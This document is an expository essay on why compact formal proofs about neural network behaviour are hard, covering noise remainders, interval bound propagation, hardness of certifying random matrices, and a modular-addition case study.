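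Some of the simpler methods prove almost nothing. In one variant, Gross and colleagues replaced max row-diff on the direct path with a bound from singular values alone, and the provable accuracy fell from 0.633 to about 0.0000034, or 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are probably the sequences that repeat a single number from 7 to 63 four times, since there are exactly 57 of them. In these sequences the head can't attend to a wrong token, and it copies numbers in this range reliably.

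The size of the true remainder also matters. The 151 copies differ in the ratio of the attention-score matrix's first singular value to its second. When Gross and colleagues applied the same strategy to every copy, those with a larger ratio tended to get tighter bounds. For one strategy based on singular values, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

In the table, the bound gets worse as the proof gets shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs*, a talk given that October, raised this as a puzzle, since one might expect a shorter proof to give a better bound if it uses more understanding of the model. They explained it with four of the figures for the attention remainder, from 1.8 to 97. The structure they had found was accurate, but a proof that uses it must also account for everything outside it, with less computation than a longer proof would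 use.

### The length budget

Multiplying the four leftover matrices takes about 230,000 multiplications, while computing the recursive bound takes about 6,000. For a longer chain, such as the ten random matrices, the number of multiplications grows only in proportion to the number of matrices, so depth alone would not be a problem for a purely linear network. The noise is an obstacle only to proofs that have to be shorter than the multiplication.

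In the Max-of-K model this restriction saves hardly any time. All the proofs in the table from sub-cubic down take between two and four million operations, because the model is too small for the growth rates to matter. They would matter with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 1,000, where *v*²*d* is 2.5 trillion and *vd* is 50 million. But a modern graphics processor can perform a few trillion operations in under a second, so even at this size researchers could multiply the matrices directly. For a product of matrices on its own, the length budget mainly serves to measure how much of the model the researchers understand.

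Multiplying the matrices shows that the remainder is small, but not why. In the slides for his February 2024 talk, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross remarked that most existing work glosses over small noise, and asked whether we even want an explanation of it.

The matrix that describes how attending to each token affects each logit poses a different problem. It has no dominant pattern to split off, because copying 64 tokens through 32 dimensions uses all the dimensions. Gross and colleagues found no useful bound on it that avoids multiplying it out, so a *v*²*d* term remains in every row of the table of proofs from the sub-cubic proof down, including the proofs they call quadratic.

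### When multiplying out is no longer possible

Ordinary networks are not linear, because between one matrix and the next they apply a function such as ReLU to every neuron. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For any one input, each neuron is either on or off, and the whole network acts like a single matrix (plus a constant) that can be computed by multiplication. But a different input may switch on different neurons, which changes the matrix. With *n* neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, far too many to multiply out one by one.

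The Max-of-K model avoids this because it has no MLP. All four matrices in the attention score come before softmax, the only nonlinear step, which the proofs handle with a separate argument. In a deeper network, a proof about many inputs has to proceed layer by layer, and matrices can be multiplied together first only between nonlinear steps.

Researchers who verify the local robustness of image classifiers have known about this problem for years. Their simplest tool is interval bound propagation. It starts with an interval for each input number, such as a pixel's brightness plus or minus ε, and uses these to compute an interval for every neuron, layer by layer. If one class's output interval lies entirely above all the others, the classifier is proven to choose that class for every input in the starting range.

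Let *c* be the list of midpoints of a layer's input intervals and *r* the list of their half-widths. Multiplying by W changes the midpoints to W*c* and the half-widths to |W|*r*, where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. Applying ReLU to both ends of each resulting interval gives the layer's output intervals.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, compare the result with the narrowest possible intervals. For a network of linear layers with matrices W₁ to W_L and inputs that vary by ε, the half-widths are

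narrowest possible: |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε

interval propagation: |W_L| ⋯ |W₂||W₁| ε.

The two lines differ only in that the first lets positive and negative terms cancel before taking absolute values. The recursive max row-diff bound also multiplies the absolute values of successive matrices, so the growth from 1.85 to 97 has the same cause as the growth of these intervals.

The underlying mistake is again to let one quantity take two values at once. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, give the example of adding 1 + x + 2y and 1 − x − 2y + z, where *x*, *y* and *z* are each between −1 and 1. The first expression is between −2 and 4 and the second between −3 and 5, so interval arithmetic puts their sum between −5 and 9. But *x* and *y* cancel, so the sum is 2 + z, which is between 1 and 3.

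A list of intervals describes a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. If a layer rotates a square by 45 degrees, the smallest such box around the result is √2 times as wide as the square. Rotating that box by another 45 degrees and enclosing it again gives a box twice as wide as the original square. After eight such rotations, the square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. Krukowski and colleagues call this the wrapping effect, a name they take from work on differential equations. They calculate that for a series of random rotations in *n* dimensions, the box from interval propagation grows by a factor of about √(2*n*/π) per layer, whereas the smallest box around the true result grows by this factor only once, however many layers there are. With 1,000 dimensions the factor is about 25, so after ten layers the intervals are about 10¹⁴ times as wide as at the start,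 while the smallest box is only about 25 times as wide.

Mao and colleagues express the loss as "tightness", the width of the narrowest possible intervals divided by the width of the intervals from propagation. For two linear layers with random weights and *d* neurons in between, their exact formula gives about 1.25/√*d*, the same √*m* law as for a single matrix product. With 500 neurons, tightness is 0.056, so the intervals are 18 times too wide. Tightness falls exponentially with depth, and their result implies that ten linear layers of this width produce intervals at least 1.8 million times too wide. In wide networks, a ReLU layer between two random matrices improves tightness by a factor of only √2.

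These networks are untrained, but training alone does not solve the problem. Mao and colleagues trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using deliberately perturbed images to make it robust. Its tightness was 0.001 for very small intervals around the inputs. Training that directly penalises wide intervals can raise tightness to 0.8 or more, but it makes the network considerably less accurate.

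### Keeping track of the cancellations

Better verifiers avoid much of this loss by carrying more information from layer to layer. In affine arithmetic, which Krukowski and colleagues recommend, each neuron has a formula such as 1 + *x* + 2*y* instead of an interval. Linear layers combine these formulas exactly, which amounts to multiplying out the matrices, so *x* and *y* cancel where they should and the wrapping effect disappears. The method also covers the rounding errors of computer arithmetic, which Gross and colleagues did not cover in their proofs.

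A ReLU neuron brings the problem back if the proof doesn't establish whether the neuron is on or off. Suppose its input *t* may be anywhere between −1 and 1. No linear formula equals ReLU over this whole range, but *t*/2 + 1/4 is never off by more than 1/4. Affine arithmetic therefore represents the neuron's output as *t*/2 + 1/4 + *e*/4, where *e* is a new variable between −1 and 1. Although *t* determines *e*, the proof lets *e* vary independently. The calculation tracks *e* exactly through later layers, including any cancellation with itself, but it doesn't account for how the errors of different neurons depend on the same inputs and so can't all be at their worst together. Each undecided neuron also adds a variable, which makes the calculation longer.

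How much this matters depends on how many neurons are undecided. Mao and colleagues put the share at around 1% for the networks and tiny perturbations common in robustness research. The other neurons stay on or off throughout the region, so the network there is almost a single matrix, and the exact method for linear layers handles most of it. A bound on accuracy over all inputs lacks this advantage, because a neuron that stayed on or off for every input would be of little use to the network. Dividing the inputs into small regions would leave fewer neurons undecided, but the proof would need so many regions that it would be close to brute force.

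Verifiers can also split an undecided neuron into two cases, on and off, and bound each separately. Every split removes one source of error but can double the number of cases. Mao and colleagues used MN-BAB, a 2022 verifier that works this way. In 2026, the certificates that Hadad and colleagues obtained from automatic verifiers were still local.

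## Why the absence of structure is hard to prove, and what else makes proofs hard

Carrying more information from layer to layer makes bounds tighter. But the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, doubts that proofs can ever scale to large networks. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC calls provable guarantees for such networks "unworkable as a long-term goal".

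ARC objects that a proof has to account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions incidental to the behaviour in question. Each of these adds an error term that needs a worst-case bound. ARC gives the example of an image network in which a neuron that detects curves passes its signal to a later neuron that also detects curves. The weights between the two seem to explain why the later neuron responds to curves, but a proof must also show that no third neuron detects the same curves and cancels the signal. Researchers usually assume that there is no such neuron until someone finds one, but that assumption isn't allowed in a proof.

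*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the same difficulty in mathematics. A best guess only has to use the connections people have noticed, while a proof has to rule out all the others. For example, a random number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" were independent, there would be infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes. There is only one, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Nobody knows of a similar obstacle for x and x + 2, so the same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs. This is the twin prime conjecture, which is still unproven.

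### Digits, sequences and hash functions

ARC claims more broadly that "it is hard to prove a lack of structure", and lists several phenomena that seem to arise from such a lack.

The digits of π are one example. A number is normal in base ten if each digit makes up a tenth of its decimal expansion, each pair of digits a hundredth, and so on. The trillions of digits of π that computers have calculated fit this pattern. Mathematicians have proved that almost all real numbers are normal, and that 0.123456789101112…, which lists the whole numbers in order, is normal in base ten. But nobody has proved that π is normal, or even that every digit appears in it infinitely often.

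The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. If the results behaved like random numbers, each tripling would be followed by two halvings on average, so an odd number would typically shrink to about three quarters of its size by the next odd number. Computers have confirmed the conjecture for every starting number up to 10²⁰. In 2019 Terence Tao proved that for any function f that grows without limit, however slowly, the sequence from almost every starting number n falls below f(n) at some point. This doesn't exclude rare numbers whose sequences grow forever or enter another loop. ARC adds that natural generalisations of the problem are undecidable, so no algorithm can settle all of them.

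The hash function SHA-256 scrambles its input into a string of 256 bits. Christiano and colleagues estimate the probability that at least one 256-bit input produces all zeros. They treat each of the 2²⁵⁶ outputs as an independent random string, which gives a probability of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Trying every input would settle the question, but nobody knows a feasible way to do that. Nobody has proved that SHA-256 lacks exploitable patterns. Its predecessor SHA-1 had some, which researchers used in 2017 to make two different files with the same output.

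The hash function is the closest of these examples to a neural network. The conjectures about π and Collatz cover infinitely many cases and may have no proof at all, but brute force can always settle a claim about a network with finitely many inputs. The question for networks is therefore how long the proof has to be.

A string of bits can be called structureless if no program much shorter than the string prints it. Almost all strings are structureless, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Yet in the 1970s Gregory Chaitin showed that for any consistent system of axioms there is a length L such that the system can't prove, of any particular string, that its shortest program is longer than L.

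It follows that nobody could prove a large enough remainder to be patternless. But a proof about a network only has to show that the remainder doesn't change the answers. In the Max-of-K model, multiplying out four matrices proves that the largest spread within a row is 1.85, whether or not the numbers contain a pattern. The difficulty of proving a lack of structure therefore doesn't imply that proofs about networks must be long. Their length depends on how much computation it takes to certify the particular consequence that the proof needs.

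### Certifying a random matrix

Computer scientists have studied this question for random matrices, and the simplest case is the overlap between random directions. In a layer with 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, random directions are very likely to have no overlap above about 0.19. Confirming this for one specific set of directions takes a dot product for each of 50 million pairs, or about 50 billion multiplications. Gross said in the AXRP interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that a faster check would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science, though he didn't name them.

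The average overlap takes less work to compute. If Φ is the matrix with one column per feature, the overlaps are the entries of the 10,000-by-10,000 matrix ΦᵀΦ. The sum of its squared entries is the same as for ΦΦᵀ, which is only 1,000 by 1,000 and takes a tenth of the multiplications to compute. This proves that the typical overlap is about 0.03. But the sum is about 100,000, which is too large to rule out two features having exactly the same direction.

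Checking every pair is still quick at this size. Sets of features are much harder. If 50 features are active at once, there are about 10¹³⁵ possible sets. The property one would like to certify for all of them comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct signals from few measurements. A matrix Φ has the restricted isometry property for sets of size *s*, with tolerance δ, if

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Φx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

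for every list x with at most *s* nonzero entries, where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For a network, x would list how strongly each feature is active, and Φx would be the resulting state of the layer. The property guarantees that no combination of *s* features nearly cancels out or becomes much larger than expected.

A random matrix with M rows and N columns very probably has this property for *s* up to about δ²M/log N, according to *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2020). Checking pairwise overlaps can certify the property if *s* − 1 times the largest overlap is less than δ, but this works only for much smaller *s*. When there are many more features than dimensions, even the best arrangement has a largest overlap of about 1/√M, so the method stops working at around *s* = √M. With a million dimensions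 and ten million features, and ignoring constant factors, the random matrix has the property up to about 62,000 active features, but the pairwise method can certify it only up to about 1,000. Ding and colleagues report evidence that certification beyond √M is computationally hard.

Part of this evidence is a theorem that Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues proved in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (2012). Testing the property is NP-hard, so no efficient test works on every matrix unless P = NP. They showed that such a test could also determine whether any *s* columns of a matrix are linearly dependent, a known NP-hard problem. Their proof sets δ extremely close to 1, so it leaves open whether there is an efficient approximate test. *Computational Complexity of Certifying Restricted Isometry Property* (2014) extends the result to approximate tests but assumes the small-set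 expansion hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about graphs.

Both results are about the worst case, so the matrices that make the test hard might be rare. *Average-case Hardness of RIP Certification* (2016) defines a good test for random matrices as a program that never accepts a matrix without the property and accepts at least two thirds of random ones. The program C has to meet a similar requirement, since its bound must be valid for all weights but tight only for the network at hand. NP-hardness doesn't rule out a good test for random matrices, and the evidence against one depends on further unproven assumptions.

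### The gap between 1.53 and 2

Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein (2019), in *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems*, studied a case in which the gap has an exact size. In this case, W is a large symmetric *n*-by-*n* matrix of random numbers, scaled so that its largest eigenvalue is about 2. The question is how large xᵀWx/*n* can be when x is a list of *n* signs, each +1 or −1.

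With 1,000 signs chosen at random, the value is typically within about 0.05 of zero. Using the signs of the leading eigenvector gives about 1.27. The maximum approaches 1.5264 as *n* grows, which follows from a formula that physicists discovered and mathematicians later proved. An efficient algorithm can find signs that bring the value arbitrarily close to this maximum, assuming a widely believed conjecture from statistical physics.

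Certifying an upper limit is different because the method must give a valid limit for every symmetric matrix, however unusual. The largest eigenvalue is always a valid limit, and for random matrices it gives 2. Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein argue that no polynomial-time program can certify a lower limit on random matrices, even by a small fixed amount ε.

1. Take a random matrix and rotate its leading eigenvectors so that they line up with a hidden list of signs, leaving the eigenvalues unchanged. The maximum of the new matrix is close to 2.
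2. A program that certifies a limit of 2 − ε for ordinary random matrices must return a higher number for the altered ones. It could therefore tell the two kinds of matrix apart.
3. Telling them apart is at least as hard as a certain statistical detection problem, and no polynomial of low degree in the data can solve that problem.
4. If low-degree polynomials fail, every efficient algorithm fails.

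The first three steps are mathematics, but the fourth is a conjecture. The argument resembles the one for worst-case ablation, where a bound can't exceed the lowest accuracy among all networks that C can't distinguish. C couldn't distinguish those networks because it skipped part of the weights, whereas here the program may read every entry but doesn't have enough time to distinguish the networks.

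The conjecture in step 4 is now known to be false in its general form. It covered problems with a certain symmetry and some added random noise. The noise matters because low-degree polynomials fail on some noiseless problems that other algorithms can solve. For example, Gaussian elimination can solve large systems of equations modulo 2, but only if no equation contains an error. The survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) reviews the known exceptions. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version that covered slower algorithms, and Songtao Mao's *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) refuted the standard version. *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026) discusses one of the earlier counterexamples and still treats low-degree bounds as convincing evidence of hardness for many natural problems, but says nobody fully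 understands which ones.

A counterexample to the general conjecture doesn't give a certificate below 2 for random matrices, so the gap between 1.53 and 2 is still plausible. But the evidence for the gap now depends more on the details of this problem than on a general rule.

### How much carries over to trained networks

These results can't explain the losses in the Max-of-K proofs. They apply to programs that can run for any polynomial amount of time, which is more than enough to multiply the four matrices and get the exact spread of 1.85. The bound of 97 came from a much stricter limit on computation.

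A certificate also only has to be good enough. The certificate of 2 is 31% above the true maximum, and this percentage doesn't grow with the size of the matrix. If a network's margin is 3, a certificate of 2 serves as well as one of 1.53. (Losses of this size could still compound over many layers.)

Also, 1.53 is the value for the worst list of signs, while a bound on accuracy concerns the fraction of inputs that go wrong, which can be much easier to bound. Over all lists of signs, the average of xᵀWx/*n* is the sum of the diagonal entries of W divided by *n*, and the variance is exactly 4/*n*² times the sum of the squared entries above the diagonal. Both can be computed in one pass over the matrix. For *n* = 1,000, the average is close to zero and the variance is about 0.002, so by Chebyshev's inequality at most 0.2% of the lists give a value more than 1 away from the average. This proof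 is short, valid for any matrix, and uses cancellation.

It works because the signs in the input are independent of one another, so the proof doesn't have to assume anything about the weights. After a nonlinear layer, the neurons are no longer independent, since they all depend on the same inputs, and exact averages become much harder to compute. For safety, the worst input may also matter more than the average, and the gap between 1.53 and 2 applies to that worst case.

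Finally, the weights of a trained network are not random draws. The leftover matrices in the Max-of-K model look close to normally distributed, but training might leave patterns that make a certificate easier to find, or harmful ones. Researchers can also change a network to make it easier to certify, whereas the matrix in these problems is fixed.

Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short description, at least for humans, of why random errors don't compound across layers. They cite the error-correction results of Hänni and colleagues on networks with random, untrained weights. No one has proved this speculation for trained networks, and the results on random matrices make it plausible only for claims about worst-case inputs.

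### What would remain without the noise

For small networks whose algorithm researchers understand, almost all the difficulty of a proof comes from noise. Gross told Filan about a project on networks trained on group operations, a family of algebraic tasks that includes modular addition. Working out how much error the idealised network could tolerate takes very little computation, but showing that the real network stays within this tolerance takes as much as running the network several times. "Essentially all" of the proof deals with error terms.

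That is partly because these tasks were chosen to be simple. Large networks pose other difficulties, which would remain even if their weights matched an explanation exactly.

One of these comes from complexity theory. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, in the paper that introduced their verifier Reluplex. The problem is to decide whether any input within given limits produces an output within given limits. The proof builds logical formulas out of neurons. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, then

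1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*)

is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Replacing *a* with 1 − *a* gives "not *a*". A network can add up many such expressions, and asking whether the sum can reach its maximum is the same as asking whether all the conditions can hold at once, which is a standard NP-complete problem. (Katz and colleagues add a device to handle inputs between 0 and 1.)

Such a network has no noise, since its weights are whole numbers with a known purpose. If some input satisfies all the conditions, that input is a short proof that they can be satisfied. If none does, there may be no short proof of that. Unless NP = coNP, which most experts doubt, no polynomial limit on proof length holds for every such network. This too is a worst-case result. It shows that no method will work for all networks, but a network trained on an ordinary task may still be easy to verify.

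Nonlinear steps make this construction possible, and they also prevent one from simply multiplying out the matrices of a deep network. Gross regards the nonlinearities as the hardest parts of a network to compress. Removing the noise would help with them only if researchers could also explain what the neurons compute together. A missing explanation can be an obstacle even in a linear part of a network. Gross and colleagues think they failed to shorten the copying part of the Max-of-K proofs partly because they don't understand how the model copies.

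A large number of inputs is less of a problem in itself, because a good explanation lets a proof treat many inputs as one case, as the cubic proof for Max-of-K does. Gross expects compact proofs to exist only to the extent that a network doesn't treat every input as a special case. If a network has memorised a million unrelated facts, a proof about it probably has to check each one separately.

An explanation can also have too many cases to check. Gross's crosscoder method needs about one run of the network for each pair of features. For the twelve million features that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, it would need about 70 trillion runs. By comparison, Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. When Filan asked about this, Gross couldn't say offhand whether the method would take less computation than running the model on the whole dataset.

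The last difficulty is specifying what to prove. The theorems of Gross and colleagues can cover any aspect of performance that has a formal specification, such as "outputs the largest number", but nobody has a formal specification for "does nothing dangerous". Gross suggested a rough substitute: prove that a second model, when asked whether the first model's output is safe, outputs "yes" for every input up to some length. He doesn't think the second model has to be very trustworthy, because a sufficiently short proof would show people why the outputs look safe and let them judge whether the reasons are good. Filan was sceptical, and the exchange left him more pessimistic about how much one must assume to get such a proof. The proof would also have to cover the second model, which has its own remainder.

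A specification can be useful without being complete. Gross gave the example of proving that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. An attacker who could run arbitrary code in the browser could make it print, so the proof also rules out all such attacks. Showing only that unwanted printing is very rare would not rule out these attacks.

### What AI theorem provers change

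AI systems have become much better at finding proofs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced a large set of results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many had proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. On average, a result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results had a formal version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Outside mathematicians have yet to review most of the rest.

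For proofs about networks, such a system could do much of the work that doesn't count towards proof length. It could look for explanations, write the program C and the argument Q, and search for facts that are hard to find but quick to check. This might shorten the known proofs considerably. Nobody has shown that 97 is the best bound on the attention remainder within its computation limit, or that 31.6% is the best provable accuracy.

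For some random logic puzzles, short proofs exist but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. A puzzle has *n* true-or-false variables and many random conditions, each on three of the variables. With enough conditions, no assignment satisfies them all, and the task is to prove it. The known efficient methods need about *n*^1.5 conditions. In 2006, Uriel Feige, Jeong Han Kim and Eran Ofek showed that short proofs almost always exist with only about *n*^1.4. The hardness results for random matrices concern programs that must find the bound themselves, so they don't rule out short proofs that take a very long search to find.

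If no short proof exists, however, a better prover can't help. Any proof requires at least reading the weights that matter, and for almost all networks nobody knows how much more work is required. Mathematicians have very few methods for showing that a statement has no short proof, so if a strong AI prover searched for one and failed, that would be evidence that none exists, but it wouldn't settle the question.

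Checking a proof also takes longer in practice than a count of operations suggests. Gross told Filan that a formal proof about software has traditionally been 10 to 100 times as long as the software, and that one proof from his doctoral work would have taken over 4,000 millennia to check. He blamed nearly all of this on inefficient proof assistants, the programs that check formal proofs, so engineers could presumably reduce it.

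Gross sees more promise in using AI to prove things about programs that AI systems write than about the AI systems themselves. An AI could write a small program for a critical task and a proof that it is safe, and people would run only the program. Filan replied that human pilots still do some critical jobs, such as landing aircraft, perhaps because nobody can write a simple program that does them as well. For tasks like these, people may want to rely on the network itself, and a proof would again have to deal with its weights.

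## Is the remainder noise, or structure not yet understood?

A remainder that looks like structureless noise may still contain a pattern. If researchers found one, they could move part of the remainder into the explanation, leaving less for the proof to bound. If the remainder behaves like random draws, there is no pattern to find, and the bounds will stay loose however well people understand the network.

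### Swapping the remainder for random numbers

The most direct test is to replace the remainder with random numbers that have the same statistics and see what changes. Gross and colleagues did this for the copy of the Max-of-K model they studied most closely. They randomized the four leftover matrices behind the attention scores in two ways, by shuffling the existing entries, which changes only their arrangement, and by drawing new entries from a normal distribution. They then multiplied the matrices, measured the largest spread within a row, and repeated this 100 times.

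Both methods gave an average spread of 1.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The real spread is just under 1.85, about four standard deviations higher. The individual entries look normally distributed, but their arrangement isn't random.

The extra size comes mostly from scores where the query and the key are both large numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest that more noise can remain there after training. A small error in attention is less likely to matter when the maximum is large, because the next-largest number is further below it on average. In a random sequence, that gap averages about 15 when the maximum is 60, but only about 2 when the maximum is 8.

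They didn't test this idea, and a count of the sequences gives some reason to doubt it. The largest number leads by exactly one in 23% of sequences with a maximum of 10, but in only 5% of those with a maximum of 60. However, far more sequences have a maximum of 60, so about 42,000 of them have a lead of one, compared with about 1,100 for a maximum of 10. Training reduces the average error over random sequences, so it should act more strongly against noise among the large numbers.

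Whatever its cause, this structure makes the remainder slightly larger than random matrices would, so the model doesn't need a hidden mechanism to keep it small. Finding the pattern would also do little for the proof, because the recursive bound of 97 uses only the sizes of entries and the spreads of rows. Shuffled matrices should therefore give a similar bound. In this case a nearly random remainder is enough to ruin the bound, although Gross and colleagues report the comparison for only one of their 151 copies.

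Gross has also described "very preliminary" results for other small networks, particularly modular addition, that point the other way. A shorter explanation leaves more of the network in the remainder. As the explanations got shorter, the results with a randomised remainder dropped steeply, much as the provable bounds did. Only a narrow band of explanations left a remainder that was structureless yet too hard to bound. Outside that band, either the proof worked or the remainder contained something the network needed.

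### Explanations that leave out too much

Most published explanations come without a proof, so researchers test them by other means, such as causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022. An explanation implies that some parts of the network don't matter and that the others respond only to certain properties of the input. Causal scrubbing replaces each part's values with its values on another input, chosen at random from those the explanation treats as equivalent for that part. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

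In his interview with Gross, Filan recalled that explanations had often held up less well under causal scrubbing than researchers had expected, so their remainders must have included parts that the network was using. Passing the test isn't enough to show that an explanation is good, because "every part of the network matters" passes automatically. Gross gave this as one reason for preferring proofs, since such an explanation doesn't make a proof any shorter.

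Language models have much larger remainders than the Max-of-K model. A sparse autoencoder leaves an error at every layer it approximates, and in 2024 several researchers compared these errors with random ones. When Wes Gurnee replaced a layer's activity in GPT-2 small with the autoencoder's approximation, the model's predictions changed about 2 to 4.5 times as much as when he added a random error of the same size.

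Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim later showed that this result depends on the kind of random error used for comparison. A layer's activity varies much more in some directions than in others. When Lee and Heimersheim gave the random errors a similar pattern of variation, the autoencoder's errors no longer had an unusually large effect. "Random numbers with the same statistics" is therefore an ambiguous standard, because a remainder can look structured or structureless depending on which statistics the random numbers match.

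Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark used a linear formula to predict the autoencoder's error from the layer's activity. The formula captured about half of the error itself and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Predictable error need not contain undiscovered features. If an approximation were 10% too weak in every direction, for example, its error would be perfectly predictable. But Engels and his co-authors found fewer signs of missing features in the unpredictable half, so at least some of the predictable half is probably structure that a better autoencoder could capture.

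### Modular addition

Researchers can check small networks more thoroughly by trying to explain the remainder and seeing whether the proof improves. *Modular addition without black-boxes* does this for a network that adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. The network has fixed attention, which averages the two inputs, followed by a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. It gives the right answer for all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

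Earlier researchers had worked out most of its algorithm:

1. The network places each input on a circle. The number *a* goes to the angle A = 2π*ka*/59, where *k* is a fixed frequency, and *b* goes to the angle B in the same way. The main model does this for four frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22).
2. It averages the two points. Their average lies in the direction (A + B)/2, or directly opposite, at a distance of |cos((A − B)/2)| from the centre.
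3. The neurons double the angle, which gives A + B.
4. Each possible answer *c*, with its own angle C, gets a score proportional to cos(A + B − C). This is highest when *c* is the correct sum.

They had established the third step only by running the network on every input, which explains nothing about how the neurons double an angle. Chun Hei Yip and his co-authors found that nearly every neuron works mainly with one frequency. Each has a preferred angle φ for its input and passes its output on at an angle of almost exactly 2φ. For one frequency, leaving aside the distance factor from the second step, the score of *c* is therefore roughly

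Σᵢ wᵢ · ReLU(cos(s + φᵢ)) · cos(C + 2φᵢ), with s = (A + B)/2,

where wᵢ is the weight of neuron *i*. The preferred angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so this sum approximates an integral over all angles φ, with each neuron supplying one box under the curve.

The integral covers a full circle, so its value doesn't depend on where it starts. This makes it possible to use θ = s + φ as the variable instead of φ, which turns the integral into

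∫ ReLU(cos θ) · cos(2θ − (A + B − C)) dθ.

The second cosine splits into cos 2θ · cos(A + B − C) plus sin 2θ · sin(A + B − C). The sine part integrates to zero because its values at θ and −θ cancel. This leaves cos(A + B − C) multiplied by the integral ∫ ReLU(cos θ) cos 2θ dθ, which equals 2/3.

The inputs and the answer are now outside the integral, so a proof about the idealised network only needs to show that one number, 2/3, is positive, rather than check 3,481 pairs of inputs against 59 answers. Gross told Filan that basically the rest of the argument then follows from the symmetry.

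The real network has a finite number of boxes, so the proof also needs a bound on the difference between the sum and the integral. Yip et al. split ReLU(*x*) into *x*/2 and |*x*|/2. The *x*/2 part is linear and easy to compute exactly. For the |*x*|/2 part, the slope of the curve is at most 2, so at a distance *t* from the point where a neuron samples the curve, the box's height is wrong by at most 2*t*. Adding up these errors takes a single pass over the neurons and gives a bound that holds for every input. A second term in the bound accounts for output angles that aren't exactly 2φ.

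| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved limit on the relative error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Actual relative error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The errors are relative to the average size of the integral, so a limit below 1 is informative. The limits apply only to the neurons' approximation of the integral, not to the network's accuracy. They are 11 to 16 times the actual errors.

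The method generalises fairly well. Yip and his co-authors trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron used the same main frequency for input and output. Those 100 networks had 358 frequencies in total. The actual error was below 0.1 for 82% of the frequencies, and for those the median proven bound was 0.40, compared with the 0.85 that a naive bound gives.

Part of the looseness comes from the method, which ignores how overestimates and underestimates cancel within a box. The main model has about 120 neurons for frequency 12. If their boxes were perfectly even, the true error would be close to zero, but the method would still give a limit of about 0.2. The rest of the looseness comes from the uneven spacing. Some stretches of the circle have too many boxes and neighbouring stretches have too few. The resulting errors also partly cancel, but Yip and his co-authors don't know how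 to calculate this cancellation quickly.

### A pattern inside the remainder

The same network also shows how a small remainder that looks like noise can contain something useful. In most neurons, the main frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variation in the input, but the explanation with only the main frequencies fitted the network's scores worse than it should have.

According to that explanation, the scores include the factor |cos((A − B)/2)|, which is the distance of the averaged point from the centre. The formula with this factor accounted for 86% of the variation in the scores. Without it, the formula accounted for 98%, although nothing in the explained part of the network could remove the factor.

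*Modular addition without black-boxes* traces the difference to a second, weaker frequency in each neuron, which is almost always twice the main one. This frequency adds a term proportional to −cos(A − B) · cos(A + B − C) to the scores. When the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle, their average is at the centre and the main signal disappears. The extra term is strongest there, because A − B is π and so −cos(A − B) is 1. In the other networks, the second frequency is also twice the main one in around 84% of neurons.

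Gross told Filan that something similar happened throughout the work on these proofs. Each time he got stuck trying to shorten one, he looked more closely and realised that he hadn't understood part of the network. His main example was the placement of the boxes, which he still can't explain.

This observation supports the view that better explanations will reduce the obstacle, but only if there is something to understand. The boxes might follow a rule learned in training, or training might have adjusted 512 neurons until their errors happened to cancel. In the second case, the list of their positions is the whole explanation. Gross's experience would be the same either way, since an unexplained coincidence also feels like a gap in understanding.

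### Comparing rival explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to decide between explanations. Their networks receive two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are only 14,400 possible input pairs, so it is easy to test them all and check how tight the proven bounds are.

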